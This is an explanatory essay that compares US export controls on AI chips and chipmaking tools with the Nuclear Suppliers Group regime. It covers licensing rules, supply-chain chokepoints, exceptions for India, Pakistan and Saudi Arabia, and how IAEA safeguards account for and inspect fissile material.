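# Semiconductor export controls compared with nuclear supplier controls

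## How states control a technology by controlling its suppliers

Supplier controls are rules by which states that make a sensitive good decide who may buy it and on what conditions. When they work, it is because a country that wants the technology cannot make every part of it at home and has few suppliers to choose from. People now often compare the controls on nuclear goods with those on semiconductors. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear goods began to agree on common conditions of sale. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the tools for making them, chiefly to China, and has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own toolmakers.

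Nuclear and semiconductor technologies are both dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a processor that trains a translation program can also help design weapons. Banning all sales would block many harmless buyers, so governments mostly decide sale by sale.

### Licences, lists and end uses

An export licence is a government's written permission for one particular export. About 95 percent of the items that leave the United States don't need one, according to the International Trade Administration's guide *U.S. Export Licenses*. Governments use a control list to identify the rest. The American list for dual-use goods is the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Each entry has a code and one or more reasons for control,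 and the seller checks those reasons against a chart of countries, because the same machine may need a licence for one country but not for another.

Suppose an American distributor has an order from a cloud company in Shanghai for 1,000 Nvidia H200s, a powerful AI processor. The H200 is on the control list and exports to China require a licence, so the distributor applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review the application, and they have 30 days to recommend a decision (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). Until January 2026, officials would have begun with a presumption of denial, meaning they would refuse the licence unless the applicant could show why it should be granted. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)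 moved the H200 and less powerful chips to case-by-case review, in which officials start with no presumption either way. The seller must first certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips.

If the distributor instead sells to a firm in Malaysia that ships the chips on to Shanghai, the second shipment is a re-export, which means a shipment from one foreign country to another of an item still under US rules. This re-export also needs a licence, and the January rule left such re-exports under the presumption of denial. If the Malaysian firm keeps the chips but has a Chinese parent, the licence requirement still applies, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May, because it depends on where the parent is headquartered.

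American rules also cover some goods that never enter the United States. Under the basic test in *What is a reexport?*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a foreign product with American parts generally falls under US rules if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent if the destination is a country that Washington designates as a supporter of terrorism. The foreign direct product rule extends licensing further, to goods that a foreign factory makes with US technology, software or equipment. In 2020, BIS extended this rule to any firm that used American technology or tools to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Few advanced chip plants run without American equipment, so the rule gives Washington a say over factories in Taiwan and South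 Korea.

An end-use rule restricts an item based on what the buyer will do with it. Under such rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse a licence even for a good that is on no control list, if it is bound for a military use or for an organisation known to work on weapons proliferation. One BIS rule, in its 2024 wording, required a licence for chipmaking equipment and materials bound for a plant in China when the seller did not know whether the plant made advanced chips.

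All of these controls aim to prevent diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported item to a buyer or use that the licence or rules forbid. Nuclear inspectors use the term for the same concern.

### Two production chains

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls the production of fissile material the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The main kinds are plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and each has one production route.

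Maden's *A guide*, an explainer from World Nuclear News, traces the uranium route from the mine. A mill extracts uranium from the ore and dries it into a powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the powder into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. At this point only about 0.7 percent of the uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. An enrichment plant raises that share by feeding the gas through centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier molecules drift toward the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so operators connect many of them in a cascade. Most power reactors need uranium with 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235, which another plant makes into fuel rods. The same kind of centrifuge can also produce the uranium used in weapons, which is 90 percent or more uranium-235.

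The plutonium route starts with spent reactor fuel. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium as it runs, and the plutonium stays in the fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021) points out that mining fresh uranium is cheaper than reprocessing. A country that wants a reprocessing plant therefore needs a reason other than the price of fuel.

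Engineers design an AI chip with specialised software. A fabrication plant then builds the chip on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns with light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, while the newer ones, which make the most advanced chips, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV). Other tools deposit material and etch it away. Packaging joins the finished processor to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. The packages then go into servers in a data centre.

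The table shows the two supply chains side by side, though their steps do not match row by row. The important comparison is where each chain has only a few suppliers.

| Nuclear chain | Suppliers | Chip chain | Suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mining and milling | More than a dozen countries; Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia produce about two thirds | Design | Many design firms, but a few mostly American companies sell the leading design software |
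| Conversion to gas | Commercial plants in Canada, China, France, Russia and the United States | Lithography | ASML of the Netherlands is the only seller of EUV machines; ASML and two Japanese firms sell DUV machines |
| Enrichment | Four operators hold nearly all capacity | Fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips |
| Fuel fabrication | Specialist firms, often the reactor makers themselves | High-bandwidth memory | Two South Korean firms and one American firm make nearly all of it |
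| Reprocessing | A handful of states | Packaging and data centres | Few firms for the most advanced packaging; many data-centre operators |

A chokepoint is a step that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot soon replace. In nuclear technology, the main one has been uranium enrichment. In 2022, Russia's Rosatom had about 44 percent of world enrichment capacity, the British-Dutch-German company Urenco 29 percent, China's CNNC 14 percent and France's Orano 12 percent, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. An agreement among suppliers that excluded Russia would therefore omit the largest one. The shortage of suppliers can also hurt the states imposing controls. American enrichment plants cannot meet the needs of American reactors, but in 2024 Congress banned imports of Russian reactor fuel material until the end of 2040, and Russia responded by restricting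 its own exports. Even experienced companies are slow to add capacity. Orano's project to enlarge its French plant by about a third should start producing in 2028, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026).

The chip supply chain has more chokepoints than the nuclear one, so the controlling states can choose where to impose restrictions, and several governments have some control over the chain. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts regard high-bandwidth memory as a key chokepoint for China, including for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. BIS restricted sales of this memory to China in 2024.

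The two supply chains also differ in what reaches the customer. A power company can buy enrichment as a service from a plant abroad, but the uranium still has to cross a border in a container that somebody can inspect. A customer who rents AI chips in a foreign data centre uses them over a network, so no controlled good moves.

### The nuclear bargain, and its absence for chips

The nuclear controls are based on the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which dates from 1 July 1968 and is available from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition. Every other country that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

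Non-weapon states promise in Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In Article III they accept safeguards, the accounting, inspection and monitoring by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful programme, including material it produces itself. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. The weapon states promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, and all parties agree in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

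The main treaty rule for nuclear suppliers is Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars parties from providing nuclear material, or equipment especially designed for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. The treaty therefore makes safeguards a condition of sale, and a buyer who accepts them has a claim to supply. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a voluntary group of 48 governments, later agreed on more detailed guidelines based on this principle.

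Many buyers of nuclear technology think the suppliers got the better deal. Wood and colleagues observed in 2008 that none of the original weapon states had disarmed and that help with peaceful technology had not been readily given, so many states that oppose nuclear weapons also resent the system for controlling them. Their complaint has force, though it depends on promises that were actually made.

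The chip controls rest on an American statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, rather than a treaty. The statute lets BIS change the rules without notice or public comment, and the January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. China has promised nothing about chips and has no right to them in return. A seller who meets every condition in the January rule gets a case-by-case review, and officials may still refuse the licence. The American government can also lift the rules in exchange for concessions, which no single government can do with the safeguards condition in the NPT. In July 2025, BIS dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms.

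Semiconductor export controls can change faster than nuclear controls set by treaty. An amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needs approval from a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can respond to a new chip, or a new way around the rules, as soon as its officials have drafted a rule.

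### Three yardsticks

The first comparison is of agreement among suppliers, measured by how many of the states able to sell an item control it, and on what terms. Agreement is strong when all of these states apply the same conditions and none sells what another has refused. It is weak when a state able to sell the item stays outside the arrangement, or when members share a control list but each decides for itself what to license.

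Some American controls have relied on weaker arrangements. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. By the late 1960s, American industry was complaining that Washington's stricter national rules gave business to European and Japanese competitors. CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is looser, and Fergusson and colleagues note that its members have no authority to block one another's sales. However, a control's strength does not always depend on how many governments take part. Dutch consent alone is nearly enough to control sales of EUV machines. Even a group of dozens of governments achieves little if the one essential supplier does not cooperate.

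Enforceability means whether anyone finds breaches and punishes them. Wood and colleagues describe the nuclear system's standard as deterrence through timely detection. Safeguards are meant to reveal a diversion of nuclear material early enough for other governments to act before a bomb is built, but they do not physically prevent the diversion. The same standard can be applied to chips. Enforcement works well when inspectors have a right of access, notice missing goods before the buyer has had full use of them, and can trigger a penalty large enough to deter the next offender.

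Under American law, an individual can face 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each criminal violation. But the Congressional Research Service reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China, and in one BIS case a serious penalty came ten years after the sales began. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, sold its tools between 2015 and 2021 to a Chinese military university that had been under US restrictions since 2015. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million.

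A chokepoint's durability is how long the controlled input stays hard to replace. US regulations already contain most of a test for this, called "foreign availability". Under that test, a control no longer serves its purpose when the target country can actually get enough items of comparable quality from a non-American source. For this comparison, the test must also count what the target country makes for itself. A substitute has to be adequate in both quantity and quality. A laboratory prototype fails on quantity, and a plentiful but much slower chip fails on quality unless the buyer can compensate by using more of them. The result is good if the target still cannot make or buy a real substitute years after the control began, and bad if a substitute arrives before the control has caused a useful delay.

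Durability is the hardest of the three to judge, because a control may itself speed up the search for a substitute, as some critics of the chip controls argue. But some of the substitution since the October 2022 rules would have happened anyway, because the Chinese government's 2014 plan had already set the goal of leading the world in every part of the semiconductor supply chain by 2030.

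## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its exceptions

Of the measures compared here, nuclear controls should do best on agreement among suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has worked on common terms of sale since 1975, and its 48 members include the home countries of the four companies with nearly all the world's enrichment capacity. Members mostly keep to those terms, but the United States and China have each made exceptions for a sale or a partner they cared about, and the United States may soon make another for Saudi Arabia.

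### From India's test to the London guidelines

On 18 May 1974, India tested a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, according to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker* (2026). Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. India had promised Canada that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. It had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and no inspector had the right to check where the plutonium went.

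Since 1971, some suppliers had been working out what Article III.2 of the treaty meant in practice, in a committee under the Swiss official Claude Zangger. The article doesn't name the equipment whose sale requires safeguards, so the Zangger Committee drew up the first trigger list. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the committee also set three conditions of supply: the buyer had to promise not to use the goods for any explosive, accept international safeguards, and demand the same terms from anyone it resold them to.

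The Zangger Committee's job was to interpret the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which France did not join until 1992. In the mid-1970s, French firms were arranging to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, so any supplier that turned down such an order risked losing it to a French competitor. The treaty also allowed its own parties to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology as long as safeguards applied to what they sold, and West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell both to Brazil.

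Seven governments therefore began meeting in London in 1975: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. More joined over the next three years. France and West Germany resisted requiring buyers to open their whole nuclear programmes to inspectors, so the guidelines published in 1978 required safeguards only on the supplied items and what came from them. That was a large concession, but probably worth making, because guidelines without France would have left the most worrying sales untouched. France announced in 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and it abandoned the Pakistani contract in 1978. West Germany made a similar announcement in 1977, though it kept its contract with Brazil. The United States had pressed both governments hard, so the London meetings were only part of the reason for these changes.

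### How the rules work

The group's account of its current rules dates from April 2026. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated it to governments the next month as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). It came from Argentina because Argentina had held the group's chair. The guidelines have two parts, each with its own list.

Part 1 covers goods made especially for nuclear use. Its trigger list includes nuclear material, reactors, heavy water, plants for conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing, and related technology and software. Exporting any of these triggers safeguards in the receiving country. Before the seller's government approves a transfer, the buyer's government must give formal assurances about peaceful use and protection against theft. It must also promise not to pass the most sensitive items to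 a third country without the seller's consent.

The NSG was inactive from 1978 to 1991, though its guidelines stayed in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had been running a secret weapons programme. It had bought industrial goods that were on no nuclear list and used them to build items that were. In 1992, the group responded with Part 2 of its guidelines, which covers dual-use items. A flow-forming machine, for example, shapes metal into thin seamless tubes, which can serve as rocket-motor casings for an aerospace firm or as rotors for a centrifuge builder. When members consider a new entry, they ask whether proliferators have actually sought the item and whether controlling it is feasible.

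Members notify each other when they refuse to license a dual-use export. If Germany refuses to license a flow-forming machine because it suspects the buyer is working on weapons, it tells the other members. If the buyer then tries a Japanese firm, Japan may not approve the sale without first consulting Germany. Japan can still issue the licence afterwards, so the rule is weaker than a promise not to undercut another member's denial, which is how people often describe it. Even so, the buyer can no longer count on the second supplier not knowing what the first one found.

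Members made a bigger change to reactor sales in 1992, when they adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. Until then, a supplier could sell a power reactor to a country with a secret bomb plant, as long as the reactor and its fuel were under safeguards. Under the 1992 rule, a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status must put all its current and future nuclear activities under safeguards before it can buy anything on the trigger list. The NPT already requires its non-weapon states to accept such safeguards from the IAEA, so the rule mainly affects India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty.

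The group later tightened both parts. In 1994, it adopted a principle that suppliers should refuse any transfer they think would contribute to proliferation, even if the buyer has signed all the relevant treaties. In 2004, members agreed to require licences for unlisted goods that a buyer might use in a weapons programme. A year later, they made effective export controls in the buyer's country a criterion for supplying trigger-list items.

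The NSG's guidelines have no legal force until a member puts them into national law. The group makes no collective decisions on licences and has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork, and the United States runs the system through which members share information. A company can be prosecuted at home for shipping a listed item without a licence. If a government licenses a sale against the guidelines, it faces complaints from other members but no penalty under the guidelines themselves.

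Members decide by consensus, so any one of the 48 can block a change. This makes new rules slow to agree, but every member has accepted the ones that pass. Consensus also gives a member that breaks a rule a say in how the group responds. China has blocked India's 2016 application to join, arguing that members should belong to the NPT.

According to the IAEA circular, members have refused listed items to few treaty parties, and almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Outsiders can't check this, because the refusal notices are confidential. The membership list is better evidence of the rules' effect. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all had unsafeguarded nuclear plants in the 1980s, and South Africa built bombs. All three accepted full-scope safeguards in the early 1990s and had joined the NSG by 1996. Access to nuclear trade was one attraction, although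 the end of military rule in Argentina and Brazil and the end of apartheid in South Africa probably mattered more.

India's experience is a fairer test, since India never gave in. Most suppliers gradually cut it off after 1974, so it had to design and build most of its own reactors. By the mid-2000s, those reactors were running well below capacity for lack of uranium. India also kept making weapons, which it tested in 1998. The controls made its civilian programme slower and more expensive without stopping the military one.

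### Stricter terms for enrichment and reprocessing

The 1978 guidelines already called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. By the early 2000s that looked inadequate, because the discovery of secret plants, some of them supplied by the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, showed that the technology was spreading. In 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling it to any country without a working full-scale plant. Other members disliked a rule that would permanently divide the world into countries with the technology and those without it. The group settled on criteria instead in 2011, after what the Arms Control Association describes as a decade-long American campaign.

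Under these criteria, the buyer must be an NPT party in good standing, with effective export controls and an agreement with the supplier that keeps safeguards in place permanently. It must also have an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access than ordinary safeguards, including access to sites the country has not declared. The one alternative is that, "pending this", the buyer is implementing "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", including a regional accounting arrangement approved by the agency's board (quoted in Arms Control Association, 2026). This suited Argentina and Brazil, which had never accepted the protocol but had a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

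Under the guidelines, suppliers should also transfer enrichment equipment in a form that the buyer cannot copy, often called a "black box". The buyer must not enrich uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent, a ceiling that dates from 1978.

### The exemption for India

In July 2005, Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they wanted civil nuclear trade between their countries. India had nuclear weapons, had not joined the NPT, and kept part of its programme closed to inspectors, so the 1992 rule prohibited such trade. The United States asked the NSG to make an exception.

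According to the group, India offered in return to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian plants under safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol. It also promised to continue its moratorium on testing, follow the NSG guidelines in its own exports and support limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, held out for tougher terms but gave way in September 2008, under heavy American pressure and after India made a new statement on testing. Members may now supply India's safeguarded civilian plants, and they report the transfers to one another.

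Supporters of the exemption could point to an immediate gain, because India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection, including some that no inspector had been entitled to visit. Critics replied that imported uranium would free India's own scarce supply for weapons. The other eight reactors stayed outside safeguards, and India's Additional Protocol is weaker than the standard version. The critics seem right that the exemption weakened the rule. Suppliers had told every buyer since 1992 that nuclear trade required full-scope safeguards, but the exemption let India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, trade without them.

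Washington mainly wanted India as a strategic partner, but the Bush administration also promised sales of American reactors. The Arms Control Association notes that no American company has sold India a reactor since the exemption. Russia has built more reactors there, and Kazakhstan and Canada have sold India uranium.

The United States at least followed the group's procedure by asking for an exemption, and every member agreed to it. China did not seek an exemption for Pakistan.

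### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan is in the same legal position as India. It has nuclear weapons, is not a party to the NPT, and accepts safeguards only on particular plants. China built a power reactor for Pakistan at Chashma, in Punjab, during the 1990s, and signed a contract for a second shortly before joining the NSG in 2004. Other members accepted that China would finish the second reactor, because the full-scope rule applies to "new" exports and the contract predated China's membership.

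China then started building two more reactors at Chashma in 2011, two much larger ones at Karachi, of about 1,100 megawatts each, in 2015 and 2016, and a fifth at Chashma at the end of 2024. China says the later reactors come under an agreement it made with Pakistan before joining the group. American officials answered that China had not told the group about any such open-ended commitment when it joined. It is hard to see how a reactor begun twenty years after China joined could count as part of an earlier commitment.

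China has a point about the treaty itself, because the reactors it built in Pakistan are under safeguards, as Article III.2 requires. Pakistan also gets its bomb material from other plants, so the reactors probably add little to its arsenal. But supplying them weakens the NSG's stricter rule, because Pakistan has a reactor supplier without accepting the condition that the group set for everyone else.

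Other members complained, without result. The group works by consensus, so it could not censure China over China's objection. The American complaint was also awkward because Washington had secured similar nuclear trade for India, Pakistan's rival, as recently as 2008. Although the rule did not stop China, it has largely held among the other suppliers, and no other major supplier has taken up reactor sales to Pakistan.

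### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

American companies can't sell reactors or nuclear fuel to another country until the two governments have a "123 agreement", named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. The American and Saudi energy ministers signed one in July 2026. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) describes a 30-year reactor deal worth tens of billions of dollars to the American manufacturer Westinghouse. Negotiations had lasted more than a decade and repeatedly stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept an Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing, but the Trump administration dropped both demands.

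The agreement starts a two-year joint study but does not itself provide an enrichment plant. If the two governments then agree in writing, uranium could be enriched in Saudi Arabia to 5 percent, which is enough for most power reactors. After a further study, the limit could rise to 20 percent. That is within the NSG's ceiling, but enriching uranium to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

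The United States would keep centrifuge design data to itself, and press reports suggest that it might build and run the plant as a black box. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to pursue it alone or with another country. Two side letters on how the deal will work remain secret and may settle some of these points.

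In place of the Additional Protocol, the United States and Saudi Arabia would have a bilateral safeguards agreement, carried out by the IAEA. It goes beyond Saudi Arabia's existing obligations. Inspectors could visit a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there, and take environmental samples. But the agreement covers only sites where the Americans and Saudis work together. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) lists the places it leaves out: undeclared sites, uranium mines and mills, and research centres with no nuclear material, such as a workshop developing centrifuges. If a visit to a covered site doesn't settle a question, the two governments and the agency would consult about what to do next.

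This gap matters because a government that wanted a bomb would have little reason to build it at a site the Americans helped run. The bilateral agreement is reasonably well designed to catch diversion from a shared plant, but it would add little if Saudi Arabia built a secret one. That is plausible, given that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its treaty obligations.

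Critics also worry about precedent. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that other buyers may now ask for the technology and refuse the Additional Protocol. The United Arab Emirates has a particular reason to ask, because its 2009 agreement with Washington, in which it gave up enrichment and reprocessing, promises it terms no worse than those of other non-nuclear-weapon states in the Middle East.

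The Trump administration has answered mostly in commercial and strategic terms. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises jobs and exports, and quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright saying the deal upholds "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". A report to Congress, quoted in PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*, blames earlier "inaction and indecision" for letting competitors get ahead. The administration's formal assessment acknowledges the crown prince's remarks but counters them with Saudi Arabia's repeated commitments to the NPT. Some outside specialists also view the deal more favourably than the Arms Control Association does. Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, welcomed the full text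 as better than he had expected.

Supporters of the deal often argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply Saudi Arabia with fewer conditions. This is plausible for reactors, since Riyadh has already sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. The argument is much weaker for enrichment technology, which neither Russia nor China has sold to Saudi Arabia, although both already cooperate with it on nuclear matters. Russia also has a commercial reason to withhold enrichment technology, because its state company prefers to sell a reactor together with fuel for the reactor's lifetime.

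Whether the deal breaks the NSG guidelines depends on the rule. The 1992 condition does not bar reactor sales to Saudi Arabia, because the country has full-scope safeguards. The 2005 criterion on export controls is more of a problem, because the administration concedes in its own assessment that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". The Additional Protocol requirement applies only to transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology, which cannot happen before the joint study is finished.

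If that happens, Washington could try to use the alternative written for Argentina and Brazil, arguing that the bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's board has to approve, is an "appropriate" one. That reading is strained, because Argentina and Brazil's arrangement covers all the nuclear material in both countries, while the Saudi one covers selected sites. The alternative's phrase "pending this" also implies that a protocol is coming, and Saudi Arabia has refused one for years. The Arms Control Association found that the administration's unclassified assessment doesn't address the deal's departure from the NSG guidelines.

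Congress has not blocked the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement so far. President Trump sent it the agreement on 24 August, which began a review period of 90 days of continuous session. The agreement takes effect at the end of that period unless both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. Democrats introduced such resolutions in the House in September and in the Senate in October. On 1 December, the Senate sponsors, Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey, expected a vote within days, but The Express Tribune judged the resolution unlikely to pass both houses while Republicans control them. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that the agreement would enter into force in December.

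Democrats take over both houses in January and could still attach conditions to exports, including an Additional Protocol. Congress once did something similar with an agreement with China. Trump has also made it a condition that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords and so recognise Israel, but the text does not mention this.

Some Republicans have had doubts as well. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and forgo enrichment and reprocessing. As secretary of state, he signed a memorandum to the president on an agreement that requires neither. The United States led the campaign for the 2011 criteria. If it now supplies an enrichment plant on the basis of a partial substitute, it will struggle to object when Russia or China offers a customer the same terms.

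## How fissile material is counted and inspected

Suppliers can make safeguards a condition of sale, but they mostly rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check what the buyer does afterwards. The agency covered about 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Its methods work well on declared material but are less effective at detecting secret plants. They also depend on governments letting inspectors in, which Iran has mostly refused to do since June 2025.

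### From declaration to inspection

Suppose a non-weapon state in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) buys a reactor and its first load of fuel. Its government sends the IAEA the reactor's design information, and inspectors check that the building matches it. When the fuel arrives, the government reports how much uranium it contains and how enriched it is. The operator then records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves, and the government reports the figures to the IAEA. About once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, and inspectors compare it with the operator's records.

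The inspectors, who have no counterpart for AI chips, also make their own measurements. They count fuel assemblies, read serial numbers and use radiation detectors to check that a sample of them contains what the operator says. At plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, they weigh containers and send samples of the material to the agency's laboratories near Vienna. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because a few stray particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its operator declared.

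Between visits, the agency uses seals and cameras. A seal shows inspectors whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. If the seals are intact and the cameras have recorded nothing unusual, inspectors can keep relying on an earlier measurement. They call this "continuity of knowledge", and if they lose it, they may have to measure everything again.

India, Israel, Pakistan and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept much less inspection than other countries. They open only some of their plants to the agency, and the five nuclear-weapon states may also withdraw material from safeguards.

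### How much, and how soon

Safeguards agreements call for timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, as an IAEA bulletin explains. To plan inspections, the agency has had to define "significant" and "timely" numerically.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA can't rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces the values in the agency's 2022 safeguards glossary, which are 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235). Only the uranium-235 counts, so one significant quantity is about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, or 42 kg at 60 percent. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, but they are not especially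 cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

The IAEA bases its timeliness goal on how long a country would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the assumptions that the country already has the secret workshops, has tested its methods on dummy material and has built the rest of the bomb. Converting pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds would then take one to three weeks. Spent fuel would take one to three months, because the country would first have to extract the plutonium.

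The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A fully prepared country could convert separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for use in a weapon in one to three weeks, so inspectors could meet their one-month goal and still be too late to stop it.

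### Measurement error at a plutonium plant

Fuel assemblies are easy to count, but a reprocessing plant cuts them up and dissolves them in acid. The operator can then only estimate the plutonium by measuring volumes and analysing samples. To check the operator's records, inspectors take the plutonium in the plant at the start of the period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what is there at the end. The result should be zero but almost never is, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors call this difference "material unaccounted for", and they can't tell from the figure alone whether the cause is a poor instrument or a theft.

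Japan's Rokkasho plant would separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year at full capacity. If measurements at a plant handling that much are uncertain by 1 percent, the annual uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The smallest diversion that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and the errors follow a normal distribution, inspectors can keep false alarms to 5 percent by raising an alarm only when the discrepancy exceeds about 130 kg. A diversion would then have to be about 260 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, to have a 95 percent chance of triggering the alarm.

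Balancing the plant's material accounts more often helps inspectors detect smaller losses sooner. In one month the plant handles about 670 kg, so a 1 percent measurement error is 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. By the same statistical test, inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg within weeks. Operators can't easily empty a large plant every month, so they estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while it runs, which adds some error. A thief could also take less than a kilogram a month and have 8 kg after a year. Adding up the monthly results helps reveal such a theft if the measurement errors are random, because they partly cancel out. But a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every month, so its errors accumulate.

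Inspectors therefore also watch for material leaving the plant. Reprocessing plants have thick shielding and few exits, and the agency can put cameras and radiation detectors at each one. These measures don't reduce the 80 kg uncertainty, but a thief would have to defeat them as well as falsify the accounts. If the monitors have recorded nothing, the missing plutonium is more likely to be in the pipes or the waste, though it is hard to say how much more likely.

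Japan had a real discrepancy of this kind at its much smaller Tokai plant. In 2003, it announced that the plant had separated 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than calculations from the spent fuel implied, a gap of about 3 percent. Officials later attributed most of it to plutonium in waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much had gone in. Few people suspected Japan of making a bomb, but the same gap would have been alarming in a country that other governments distrusted.

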